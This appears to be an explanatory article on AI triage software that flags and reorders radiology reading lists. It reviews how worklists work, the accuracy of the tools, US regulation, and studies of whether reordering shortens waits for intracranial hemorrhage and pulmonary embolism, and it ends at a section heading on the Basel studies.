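# AI Worklist Prioritization in Radiology and Clinical Triage Queues

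## How radiology reading lists work and what AI triage tools change

A radiology reading list, or worklist, is the queue of imaging exams waiting for a radiologist to interpret them. Over the past decade, hospitals have begun using software that analyzes each new exam before a radiologist opens it and flags the exam if it detects possible signs of a particular urgent condition. The hospital can then move flagged cases up the list or alert someone to them. US regulators call these products computer-aided triage and notification software, but they are commonly known as AI triage tools. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of an exam into nine stages, from the doctor's order to the follow-up. Triage tools act at the sixth stage, after the scan and before anyone interprets it.

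Two conditions come up often in the research. One is intracranial hemorrhage, which is bleeding inside the skull, either within the brain or in the space around it. The growing pool of blood can press on the brain. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018) noted in *Advanced machine learning in action* that nearly half of the deaths it causes come in the first 24 hours. Early treatment, such as reversing a blood thinner, can keep the bleed from spreading.

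A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs and can overload the right side of the heart. It kills an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 people a year in the United States, and about a quarter of people with a large one die suddenly, according to *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026).

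### From the scanner to the report

Suppose an elderly man hits his head in a fall and the emergency department orders a head CT (computed tomography, an X-ray scan that produces cross-sectional images). The scan ends at 14:10. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's image archive (PACS), and the exam appears on the reading list with a priority label.

At Geisinger, the Pennsylvania health system where Arbabshirani's team worked, every exam is labeled either "stat" (at once) or "routine". Emergency department exams are stat by default. For all other patients, the ordering doctor chooses the label, mostly by how ill the patient is and how likely a critical finding seems. Software then sorts the list by fixed rules, with stat exams on top in order of scan time, and radiologists work down from the top. In effect, they read exams first-in, first-out (in order of arrival) within each label.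 Some hospitals also use an "urgent" label between stat and routine.

How soon a scan is read depends heavily on its priority label. Geisinger's radiologists typically interpret stat exams within an hour. For routine head CTs that stayed routine during a trial in early 2017, Arbabshirani and colleagues found a median time to interpretation of 512 minutes, or about eight and a half hours.

Yet the urgency labels are often poor. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat et al., 2020) reports that the urgency information from ordering doctors is often incomplete or ambiguous, and that many institutions still read the whole list first-in, first-out. In 2016, one Colorado hospital system replaced the labels "stat", "urgent" and "routine" with a numbered scale because the words did little to help staff organize their work, according to UCHealth's *Picture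 this* (2016). Even a carefully assigned label is limited because someone chooses it before the scan. If every emergency exam is marked stat, nothing on the list distinguishes a man with a bleed from the four people ahead of him who have only headaches, because nobody has looked at their images yet.

Suppose one radiologist is on duty, needs six minutes per exam, and has just opened another exam when the man's scan ends. Four stat exams are ahead of his, so the radiologist opens the man's scan at 14:40, reads the images, dictates a report and signs it at 14:46. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) often signs a preliminary report first, and a staff radiologist later confirms or corrects it.

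### Waiting and reading

Turnaround time is the time from the end of the scan to the report, which is 36 minutes in this invented case. It consists of wait time, the 30 minutes before the radiologist opened the exam, and reading time, the six minutes from opening the exam to signing the report.

Researchers measure delays between different points, so figures from different hospitals should be compared with some care. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, define wait time as the time from the completed scan until a radiologist first opens the case. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, measured nearly the same interval, called "scan view delay", but started when the archive showed the study as complete. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact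 of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, measured turnaround time at a single academic center, from the completed scan to the first preliminary report.

Even the starting point, the end of the scan, can be recorded wrongly. Staff at that center entered it by hand, and in 5,327 of 16,579 exams, nearly a third, the time they entered was after the report was complete. Thompson's team had to exclude those exams.

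In the same study, scans clearly spent more time waiting than being read, though the split is a rough estimate. The archive recorded when a reader closed an exam but not when the reader opened it, so the researchers estimated reading time from the gap between one closing and the next, for residents only. Chest CTs for suspected embolism took an average of 12.1 minutes to read when they showed a clot and 11.4 when they did not, compared with 6.1 for other exams on the same readers' lists. Before the hospital had a triage tool, mean turnaround time for the scans that showed a clot was 68.9 minutes during working hours. Subtracting the reading time leaves about 57 minutes of waiting, although a minority of very long waits raised the mean (the median turnaround time was 35.4 minutes).

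An AI triage tool changes how long exams wait to be read. If it flags the man's head CT within a minute or so and the exam goes to the top of the list, the radiologist opens it at 14:16 instead of 14:40. The four exams that were ahead of it each start six minutes later, a combined delay equal to the 24 minutes he gains. Prioritizing an exam can't save more time than it would have waited, so the possible savings depend on how busy the reading room is. Queueing theorists express this as traffic intensity, the reading work arriving divided by the capacity to do it.

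Reading time should change much less, since the radiologist still has to go through the whole exam. Thompson and colleagues had no data on this, so they assumed no change in their model of the reading room. That is plausible, but reading could also become faster or slower. A radiologist who knows that software suspects a bleed may find it sooner, or may spend extra minutes looking for one that isn't there. A case's place in the sequence can also affect the radiologist's judgment (an order effect).

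### What the tool does with an exam

When an exam reaches the archive, a copy first goes to a server inside the hospital, as at Geisinger, or to a private cloud, as at Emory University's 17-facility health system in Atlanta, which uses tools from Aidoc. The tool then checks whether it can handle the exam, usually from the scan type and body part recorded in the image file. A tool for lung clots on CT, for example, ignores a chest X-ray. Radiologists who read the scans a tool covers also read many other exams, so the tool assesses only some of the exams on their reading lists.

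The software then analyzes the images. Geisinger's tool, one of the first in clinical use, shrank each head CT to 24 slices of 256 by 256 pixels and adjusted the contrast so that blood stood out. Four neural networks, trained on about 37,000 earlier head CTs with labels from the radiologists' reports, each scored the whole exam. The software averaged the four scores and labeled the exam "hemorrhage" if the average was above a fixed threshold and "no hemorrhage" otherwise. The analysis took 2.3 seconds on average. Transfers add to the delay in practice, though probably not by much. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* gives a time to notification of 13.1 seconds for an Aidoc tool, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2022, that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

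The AI tool gives a yes-or-no result for the whole exam. Radiologists at Emory see only that flag at their workstations, without a score.

Hospitals can use an AI tool's positive result in several ways. One is active reordering, which automatically moves the flagged case up the reading list. At Geisinger, the software changed the flagged exam's label from routine to stat and immediately re-sorted the list, without the radiologists' knowledge. The tool ran only on routine exams, so it would not have helped the man in the emergency department, whose scan was already stat. To help him, a hospital would have to let the tool reorder cases within the stat group as well.

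Passive notification flags an exam without changing the order of the reading list, using either a marker beside the exam or a pop-up on another of the radiologist's screens. O'Neill and colleagues (2021) tried both and then active reordering with the same hemorrhage tool, and only reordering shortened the wait. A phone message can also bypass the reading list altogether. Viz.AI Contact, a tool for blocked arteries in the brain, texts a stroke specialist while the ordinary review of the scan continues. The specialist must still view the images on a clinical workstation before acting.

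A hospital that runs several tools also has to decide how to rank their flags. Mastrianni and colleagues note that no universal standard exists and describe two options. The hospital can treat all flagged cases as one group and read them in order of arrival, or it can rank them by disease, for example by putting a suspected blocked artery ahead of a suspected bleed.

### How often the flag is right

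Four measures describe a tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the tool flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that do not. Both tools and radiologists produce false negatives, which are diseased cases they classify as normal.

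Emory's figures for its embolism tool make a convenient example. Mansuri and colleagues compared the tool's flags with the radiologists' reports for 30,678 chest CTs done for suspected embolism between April 2023 and April 2025. Clots were present in 10.7% of them, sensitivity was 86.8% and specificity 99.1%. Scaled to 1,000 exams, that comes to:

| | Embolism present | No embolism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
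| Flagged | 93 | 8 | 101 |
| Unflagged | 14 | 885 | 899 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Of the 101 flagged cases, 93 have a clot, a positive predictive value of about 92%. Of the 899 unflagged cases, 885 have no clot, a negative predictive value of about 98%. That value is high partly because most patients scanned have no clot. The 14 false negatives are still 13% of all patients with an embolism, and under active reordering they wait behind the flagged cases.

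A tool's predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If only 10 exams in 1,000 contained a clot, the same tool would flag about nine of them and about nine exams without a clot, so half of the flags would be false alarms that move ahead of other patients' exams.

False negatives are more common with some types of clot than others. At Emory, the tool caught 99.3% of saddle emboli, the large clots that straddle the point where the main lung artery divides, but 72.9% of emboli in the smallest branches it was tested on. It caught 89.7% of acute clots and 65.3% of older ones. This pattern partly suits a triage tool, which is meant to find the patients who cannot wait, but it also means that an unflagged exam cannot be assumed to be normal.

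These numbers probably overstate the tool's performance slightly. The radiologists could see its flags when they wrote the reports used as the reference, and the study excluded 9,812 exams whose reports were inconclusive or described the images as inadequate. Even so, the sensitivity was lower than the 94.9% in the manufacturer's submission to the FDA.

Errors in the reference standard can also make a tool look less accurate than it is. In Geisinger's 2017 trial, the software flagged 94 of 347 routine head CTs, and the reading radiologists reported a hemorrhage in 60, for a positive predictive value of 64%. A neuroradiologist who did not know the purpose of the review then reread the other 34 scans and judged that four probably did show bleeding that the first readers had missed.

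Someone also has to choose the threshold at which the tool flags a scan. Geisinger's team accepted false alarms on one in five scans without a bleed, and at that threshold the tool flagged 73.0% of the test scans with a bleed. A lower threshold would have caught more bleeds but also moved more scans without a bleed to the top of the list.

### The US regulatory category

The FDA authorized the first tool of this kind, Viz.AI Contact, in February 2018. The company had submitted a retrospective study of 300 CT scans that compared the software with two neuroradiologists, along with clinical evidence that it could alert a specialist sooner. Because no comparable product was on the market, the FDA used its De Novo pathway, which is for new types of low- to moderate-risk device, and created a new device class. Makers of later tools can use the shorter 510(k) pathway by showing that their product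 is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA (2020) added the class to federal regulations on January 22, 2020, as 21 CFR 892.2080.

The rule defines the category largely by limits on the software. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". The device also may not mark or highlight a location in the image. Software that does so belongs to a related category, whose rule excludes triage. An AI triage tool can therefore prompt a radiologist to read an exam sooner, but it cannot show where a bleed is or clear an exam as normal so that nobody reads it.

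The ban on removing cases only partly protects patients. Active reordering can push a case from third place to ninth without removing it, and the rule sets no limit on how far back a case may go or how long it may stay there. Manufacturers must show that their device provides "effective triage", and the rule's example of this is a shorter time to review for the prioritized images. The rule does not mention the time to review for the rest.

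Counts of these tools vary with the method. Mastrianni's group, who work at the FDA, wrote in November 2025 that the agency had cleared more than 87. Innolitics, a consultancy, has a newer count based on FDA product codes, two of which fall under the triage rule. Its page *QAS · Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software* lists 85 clearances, the latest from May 14, 2026, and *QFM · Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions* lists another 39, the latest from December 2025. These 124 clearances represent fewer distinct products, since a company may need a new clearance when it changes a tool or adds a condition. Aidoc alone holds 30, many under the name BriefCase. Newer products also look for more conditions. The FDA cleared a2z-Unified-Triage in November 2025 to look for seven acute abdominal conditions at once, as Imaging Technology News reported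 in *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*.

The FDA has so far kept its 510(k) review in place. On April 1, 2026, it refused a petition from Harrison.ai to let manufacturers release some new triage and detection tools without that review if they met certain conditions. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency rejected, among other arguments, the claim that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong, because a patient's true condition may not be known until after the error has led to a misdiagnosis. Clearance still requires only modest proof. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) counts 1,059 cleared radiology AI devices of all kinds and finds registered prospective trials for three of them.

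### Three views of the practice

Some argue that active reordering helps patients because radiologists see dangerous bleeds and clots sooner. Others argue that the tools save little time in practice, because the most urgent exams already reach a radiologist quickly and many reading lists are too short for reordering to matter. Still others argue that reordering puts other patients at risk. If the tool misses a patient's urgent condition, or was never built to look for it, they argue, that patient waits longer behind the flagged cases and may get a less careful reading.

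## The case that reordering speeds urgent diagnoses

The argument for active reordering starts from the fact that a scan's priority label depends on what the doctor suspects. Doctors order a scan as stat if they suspect something urgent and as routine otherwise, which sorts patients well when they are right. But a patient with a slow bleed and vague symptoms gets a routine label, so the one test that would reveal the bleed waits in the slowest part of the reading list. More careful labeling can't solve this because the doctor chooses the label before the scan, so a person or software has to look at the images before the reading order is set.

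Arbabshirani and colleagues describe such a patient from Geisinger's 2017 trial. An 88-year-old woman on a blood thinner had been in an altered mental state for a week. Her doctor first blamed a sedative, but stopping it made no difference, so he or she ordered a routine outpatient head CT. The software detected a bleed and changed the scan's label from routine to stat, and a radiologist read it within 39 minutes. The hospital admitted her and reversed the blood thinner, and a second scan 36 hours later showed that the bleed had not grown.

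Outpatients like her also depend more on the radiologist than emergency patients do. Neurosurgeons often act on an emergency head CT before the radiologist finishes reading it, but a family doctor usually waits for the report.

Software can analyze images almost immediately. In emergency head CTs, the AI result came about 59 minutes before the radiologist's, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026). The study did not involve reordering a worklist, so this figure is at best an upper limit on the time reordering could save there.

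### Geisinger's routine head CTs

Geisinger's trial ran from January 6 to March 24, 2017. The 94 head CTs that the software upgraded to stat waited a median of 19 minutes for a radiologist's interpretation, compared with 512 minutes for those that stayed routine. The spread of the routine waits implies that at least a quarter of those scans waited more than a day.

These two medians come from different scans in the same weeks, though later papers often present them as a fall over time. El Rai and colleagues, for example, write that the tool reduced the median from 512 to 19 minutes. The comparison is still informative, because the radiologists did not know about the upgrades and would presumably have left the 94 scans in the routine queue otherwise. But the trial mixed inpatients with outpatients, and if the flagged scans came more often from inpatients, they might have had a shorter wait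 anyway.

The supporters' argument also applied to few patients. Only five of the upgraded scans showed new bleeds in outpatients, or about one in 70 scans the software checked. One of the five was a 76-year-old man with headaches and dizziness six weeks after a fall. A radiologist read his scan in eight minutes, but his doctors chose to observe him and did not operate until 12 days later, so the speed probably mattered less for him than for the woman on the blood thinner. At the 70% sensitivity the team measured during the trial, roughly 26 other scans with bleeds stayed in the routine queue.

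### Why routine and incidental cases gain most

Waits differ greatly between patients, and so does the time a flag can save. Ginat showed this with 8,723 head CTs from one academic hospital between May 2020 and February 2021. The tool moved flagged scans up the list and displayed an alert. The waits below are the minutes from a scan's completion to its first opening, and they exclude scans with no recorded setting.

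| Setting | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | Average wait, flagged | Average wait, unflagged | Median wait, flagged | Median wait, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 201 | 3,398 | 72 | 85 | 14 | 16 |
| Inpatient | 1,457 | 2,130 | 352 | 390 | 298 | 298 |
| Outpatient | 39 | 379 | 70 | 674 | 35 | 326 |

Flagged outpatient scans waited about ten hours less on average than unflagged ones, though only 39 outpatient scans had a flag. For inpatients, the averages differed by 38 minutes but the medians were identical, so the typical inpatient scan was read no sooner. The difference for emergency scans could easily be due to chance, and with a median wait of 16 minutes, there was little left to cut. Ginat's explanation is that radiologists already read emergency scans first, and that the overnight emergency radiologists read little else.

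Batra, Xi and Peshock (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Reduces Turnaround Time For Interpretation of CT Angiograms*, found a similar pattern for suspected lung clots at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. Before the hospital had the tool, radiologists read stat exams first, then urgent, then routine. Afterwards, any exam the tool flagged went to the top. A flagged routine exam therefore passes exams in all three groups, while a flagged stat exam passes only the stat exams ahead of it.

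The results fit that account. The team measured turnaround from when the technologist marked the exam as ended until the first report, preliminary or final. Routine exams averaged 86 minutes before the tool was introduced, and flagged routine exams averaged 45 minutes afterwards. Turnaround for stat and urgent exams did not change significantly.

The team's journal paper, also from 2023, compared October 2018 to March 2019 with the same six months a year later. It covered 2,501 exams, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Triage of CT Pulmonary Angiography Exams for Acute PE?* For exams that showed a clot, mean turnaround time fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Nearly all of the gain came from the wait, which fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes, while reading time stayed at about 26 minutes, according to Medical Xpress' *AI cuts CT turnaround and wait times for positive pulmonary embolus*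 (2023). During regular hours, the wait fell only for routine exams, from 43.7 to 15.3 minutes.

Other hospitals have measured larger gains, smaller gains or none. At the academic center that Thompson and colleagues studied, mean turnaround during working hours for scans showing a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes after the center introduced the tool.

The largest gain came from incidental pulmonary embolisms, which are lung clots that appear on scans done for another reason, such as checking on a tumor. The ordering doctor has no reason to mark these scans as urgent, so they are the clearest example of the supporters' argument. Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis*, studied 11,736 chest CTs at a cancer center with a backlog of unread exams. Almost all the patients were outpatients,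 and 1.2% of the scans showed a clot.

The researchers compared three 15-week periods. From April to July 2019, radiologists worked as usual. From November 2019 to February 2020, staff radiologists looked through all new scans for clots during working hours, immediately reported any they found and returned the rest to the list. From June to September 2020, an Aidoc tool did the screening. For scans with a clot, the median time from appearing on the reading list to the final report was 7,772 minutes (more than five days) in the first period, 4,983 minutes (about three and a half days) in the second and 148 minutes (about two and a half hours) in the third.

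The middle period tested whether people could screen the scans for clots themselves. The researchers found that this manual screening brought no clear improvement over the usual routine. They attributed this to the labor involved, since screening takes a lot of time and only about one scan in 70 contained a clot. The tool returned its result in a median of three minutes, almost always before a radiologist had opened the scan.

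Topff's team also found that radiologists had often overlooked these clots. In the first two periods, the reports for 47 of the 105 scans with a clot did not mention it, although the software later detected it. In the third period, the radiologists missed one of 38. The software probably achieved this improvement more through the heat map that showed radiologists where to look than through the order of the list. US rules bar triage tools from showing a location, so a hospital that used one to reorder its list might not see the same improvement.

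The benefit also depended on the software catching the clot. In the third period, radiologists took a median of 62 minutes to open the 34 scans that it correctly flagged. The four scans whose clots it missed waited between 21 hours and almost nine days.

A more recent study suggests that other hospitals should expect less benefit. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) compared the last four months of 2022 with the same months of 2023 at a large hospital that introduced AI tools for lung clots in between. Radiologists reported incidental clots on 0.63% of eligible scans, up from 0.35%. But the tool never analyzed 21.3% of those scans, and its sensitivity on the rest was 65.6%, compared with 91.6% at the cancer center. Counting every eligible scan, it caught 60% of the clots, so moving flagged scans up the queue would not have helped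 four in ten patients with incidental clots. The cancer center's backlog was also unusual. In RSNA's *AI Helps Identify Incidental Findings* (2025), Topff said that the benefits matter most where reports take a long time.

### What before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out

Most of this evidence compares a hospital before and after it installed a tool. Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020), in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*, list other things that may change between the two periods, including staffing, workflow, and the mix of cases. In the Dallas study, 15.1% of exams showed a clot in the first period and 12.3% in the second, according to AuntMinnie's *AI reduces report turnaround time for PE-positive CTPA exams*. The second period ended in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic reached American hospitals.

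Waiting times for unflagged exams offer a rough check on whether reordering explains faster reads of flagged ones. Reordering only shifts waiting from some exams to others, so unflagged exams should wait as long as before, or slightly longer. If their waits also get shorter, something besides the new order must be contributing.

The Dallas results show no sign of a general speed-up. In the meeting abstract by Batra and colleagues, flagged routine exams waited an average of 13 minutes, while routine exams that kept their place in the queue waited 68. Routine exams had waited 59 minutes before the tool, and the rise to 68 is within the range of chance. Topff's team tested for a general speed-up by comparing scans with and without clots within each period. The gap between them widened sharply only when the tool was in use.

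Two studies from 2026 do less well. *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) examined a network whose radiologists read emergency head CTs remotely. It compared 283 patients from June 2020, before the network had an AI tool, with 289 from June 2021. The mean time from the images' arrival in the archive to assessment fell by 13.7 minutes, and report turnaround time fell by 26.6 minutes. Overnight, both fell by 26 minutes.

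These averages cover all patients, only 12% of whom had a bleed. For patients with a bleed, the time to assessment fell by 31.4 minutes, but with only about 35 of them in each group, the drop was not statistically significant. The figures also imply that patients without a bleed were assessed about 11 minutes sooner on average, which reordering alone can't explain. The radiologists could see the AI's results, which may have helped them finish negative scans faster, or the network may have run more smoothly in 2021. Three of the seven authors work for Avicenna.AI, a company that sells medical imaging AI.

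Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, report far larger gains, but their study design makes it hard to tell what caused them. Eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays again, this time with software that had sorted the list by urgency and drafted reports for them to edit.

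The researchers measured turnaround time from the start of each reading session, not from the end of the scan. The mean fell from 876 to 82 minutes. The median for critical X-rays, those with signs of a collapsed lung or free air in the abdomen, fell by 97%, from 563 to 19 minutes. But the median for normal X-rays, which the software put last, also fell by 90%, from 672 to 64 minutes. Much of the change must therefore have come from something other than the order. Faster reporting was clearly part of it, since the median time from opening an X-ray to finishing its report dropped from two minutes to about half a minute.

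Faster reporting may not explain the whole difference in turnaround between the sessions. The eight radiologists averaged about 130 X-rays each, which is less than four and a half hours of work at two minutes apiece. The mean turnaround of more than 14 hours in the first session therefore probably includes breaks or other duties. The second session alone is a better guide to the effect of triage. In that session, critical X-rays had a median turnaround 45 minutes shorter than normal ones, whereas the urgency groups did not differ significantly in the first. Only 28 of the X-rays were critical, and Sridharan and colleagues note that they could not separate the contributions of triage and drafting.

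Random assignment deals with most of these problems, and Wismüller and Stockmaster used it. For 14 consecutive days, an Aidoc tool checked all 620 head CTs from two scanners that served inpatients and emergency patients at a teaching hospital in Rochester, New York. It flagged 122 as positive. A computer then randomly selected which flags the radiologists would see, showing 66 and hiding 56. Both groups of scans came from the same days, staff and queue. A radiologist who saw no flag couldn't know whether the tool had found nothing or the trial had hidden the result.

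Turnaround time, from the moment the scan became available to radiologists until the first report that clinicians could see, averaged 73 minutes with the flag and 132 without it. Of all the hemorrhage studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that the flag itself saved time, but it is far from conclusive. Turnaround times varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 143 and 193 minutes. Based on those figures, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to two hours. The researchers also used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. Its result was below the usual 5% threshold, but a conventional two-sided test would give about 6%.

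This trial, like the Geisinger and Chicago studies, compares flagged and unflagged cases from the same queue. Moving flagged cases up makes unflagged patients wait longer, so the gap between the groups includes that added delay as well as the time saved on flagged cases. The effect was probably small in Rochester, where 66 scans were flagged over two weeks, but it would grow with the share of exams a hospital moves up.

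### Moving a case or only marking it

Hospitals can use the same tool very differently, and the difference seems to matter a good deal. O'Neill and colleagues introduced their hemorrhage tool at a busy academic neuroradiology practice in three steps between September 2017 and March 2019, first with the pop-up, then with the marker and finally with reordering. They adjusted the wait times for the state of the queue so that a quiet month would not be mistaken for an effect of the software.

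Only the last step shortened the wait. Flagged exams then waited 12.0 minutes on average, compared with 15.5 for unflagged exams. The 3.5-minute difference is modest, but it appeared at every priority level and was largest for routine exams. Because the algorithm stayed the same throughout, its accuracy can't explain why only the last step worked.

The broadest comparison, a review of 38 studies of AI triage by Momin and colleagues in *European Radiology*, points the same way. Active reordering cut turnaround time by 43.7% and passive notification cut it by 7.6%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The difference is large, but the hospitals that chose to reorder may have had longer queues to begin with than those that chose only to notify. A 43.7% cut would save less than seven minutes on a 15-minute wait and more than two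 days on the backlog at Topff's cancer center. Yi and colleagues' abstract also gives the reduction as "up to" 43.7% in some settings, which would make it a maximum rather than a typical result.

Flagging exams can sometimes help even without reordering them. The Rochester trial only flagged exams on the reading list, and flagged scans still had the shorter turnaround. At the cancer center, the tool showed flagged scans in a bright color, and turnaround fell from days to hours.

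*Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* (2025) followed two general radiologists at a Seoul hospital for 35 days before and 35 days after the hospital installed an AI hemorrhage tool on January 5, 2024. The tool gave each of 415 head CTs on the list a score from 0 to 100, and the radiologists chose what to read next. Before the installation, they mostly read scans in the order they were taken, with a correlation of 0.61 between scan order and reading order (1 would mean identical orders). Afterwards, the correlation was almost zero (0.01). Scans with a bleed moved from a median of about seventh in the day's reading to first or second, and the share of these scans read in the first quarter of the day's readings rose from 49% to 76%.

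Reading order is a better measure here than turnaround time. Turnaround also fell for scans without a bleed, which suggests that other things changed in the department, and the hospital did fewer eligible scans in the second period (415, down from 541). A general speed-up would shorten every wait without changing the order in which scans are read. The change in order is therefore good evidence that the two radiologists used the scores, though it can't show how many minutes this saved their patients.

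These results are compatible with O'Neill's if a marker works only when radiologists act on it. In O'Neill's practice, exams waited about 15 minutes, so a radiologist who ignored the marker would soon reach the flagged exam anyway. At the cancer center, ignoring a marker could delay an exam by several days, so radiologists had far more to gain from looking for the colored line. Automatic reordering takes less effort because the flagged exam is already next on the list, while a marker requires the radiologist to notice it and choose to read out of turn every time.

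## The case that reordering saves little time in practice

Skeptics accept that a flag can save hours on an outpatient scan in a long backlog. But they argue that most patients with a dangerous bleed or clot arrive through the emergency department, where doctors already suspect something serious and order the scan as stat. Because stat scans already have the shortest waits, a flag saves these urgent patients the least time.

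Ginat's hospital moved flagged scans up the list, yet flagged emergency scans waited hardly less than unflagged ones. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* gives a p-value of 0.37 for this difference, so a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time if the flag had no effect. Yi and colleagues report that, in a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, the average saving was 12.3 minutes for lung clots but only 4.3 minutes for brain bleeds.

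In *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* (2024), Bark and colleagues estimated how much time reordering could save, using 2,306 head CTs from one hospital. They compared the delay for each patient whose scan the tool marked as positive with the median delay for negative scans in the same urgency category. According to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, 139 patients could have gained some time, with a median of about 13 minutes. Only 17 would have gained half an hour or more, and all 17 had routine scans.

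Good departments also have informal ways around the list. At the University Hospital of Basel, a radiologist goes to the scanner for the most severe trauma cases and makes the diagnosis in the control room. For other emergency scans, radiologists phone the result to the emergency department before they write the report (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022, *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*). Reordering the list can't help the trauma patients, because a radiologist reads their scans before they join it.

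Finally, skeptics argue that the tools create work. A radiologist has to check every flag, including the wrong ones, which leaves less time for other patients' scans.

### The Alabama studies

The most natural study for skeptics to cite comes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) compared two periods of 2021, after the hospital had installed an Aidoc hemorrhage tool. Neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists read head CTs without the tool's results from May 12 to June 30, and with them from September 30 to December 4. The notification was passive, in that a pop-up window told the radiologist about each suspected bleed but was separate from the reading list and did not change its order.

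The study covered 9,954 scans from 7,371 patients. For scans with a bleed, mean report turnaround time was 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it (p = 0.11). Accuracy (99.5% without AI, 99.2% with it) and sensitivity (98.6% without, 98.9% with) did not differ significantly. Specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3% (p = 0.004), which was significant at the study's threshold of 0.01. The researchers used a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05 because they were testing five accuracy measures at once.

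The small drop in specificity means that radiologists reported a nonexistent bleed on about seven in every 1,000 bleed-free scans, up from two. The true change may be larger, because a panel of radiologists reviewed every scan on which the report and the software disagreed, but only some of those on which they agreed. If a radiologist repeated one of the software's mistakes, the panel may never have looked at that scan.

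The turnaround result is harder to interpret. The mean was almost two and a half hours, so the usual explanation, that there was little time left to save, doesn't obviously apply. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, Savage's team suspected the pop-up window, because radiologists had to look outside their worklist to use it. Aidoc objected that the study timed the final report, but radiologists often phone in an urgent result and finish the report later. If so, the study could have missed a real saving. But the objection also partly supports the skeptics, since a department that phones in its urgent results depends less on the order of its list.

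Two features of the study could have hidden a benefit. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* notes that it included follow-up scans as well as first scans. Doctors often already know about the bleed on a follow-up scan, so a flag gives the radiologist little reason to hurry. The second period also seems to have been busier, with about 95 scans a day (6,238 in 66 days) compared with about 74 in the first (3,716 in 50 days). If those counts reflect the real workload, turnaround might have risen further without the tool. The study can't settle this because it was not randomized, a weakness it shares with the before-and-after studies that favor the tools.

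The same group had already tested an Aidoc tool for suspected lung clots (Rothenberg and colleagues, *Radiology*, October 2023). They compared 503 chest CTs read without the tool with 1,023 read with it, in two phases three months apart. The tool again sent passive notifications outside the reading list. Mean turnaround time fell from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, according to Thompson and colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

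For scans with a clot, the wait fell from 21.5 to 11.3 minutes (p < 0.001), according to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*. However, interpretation time rose from 27.7 to 31.9 minutes (p = 0.06). If that rise was real, it offset about two-fifths of the ten minutes the alert saved. Radiologists missed 12.3% of clots without the tool and 6.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The improvement was statistically significant only for clots classed as clinically insignificant, where the miss rate fell from 33% to 14% (p = 0.04).

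The finding of no significant difference is weaker evidence here than in the hemorrhage study. The published percentages imply that only about 73 scans in the first phase and 164 in the second showed a clot. With so few positive scans, an eight-minute saving could be real and still not reach statistical significance. The Dallas study, which supporters cite as a success, found a saving of about 12 minutes, so the two hospitals' results differ less than their conclusions do.

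Still, the Alabama saving came from scans that residents had helped to read. When the researchers excluded those scans, mean turnaround was 40.8 minutes without the tool and 39.6 with it, according to *Study Shows Mixed Results with AI Software for PE Detection* (Hall, 2023). Rothenberg's team concluded that AI was unlikely to make their department more efficient because its reports already took less than an hour on average, but they thought practices with longer turnaround times might benefit.

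According to Thompson and colleagues, the group's 2024 study, also led by Savage, found no significant change in turnaround time (p = 0.26) even for incidental clots, the supporters' clearest case. At Topff's cancer center, by contrast, turnaround time fell from days to hours. Thompson's summary doesn't specify whether the Alabama tool reordered the list or only annotated it, so the result is hard to use as evidence for or against active reordering.

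### The Basel studies

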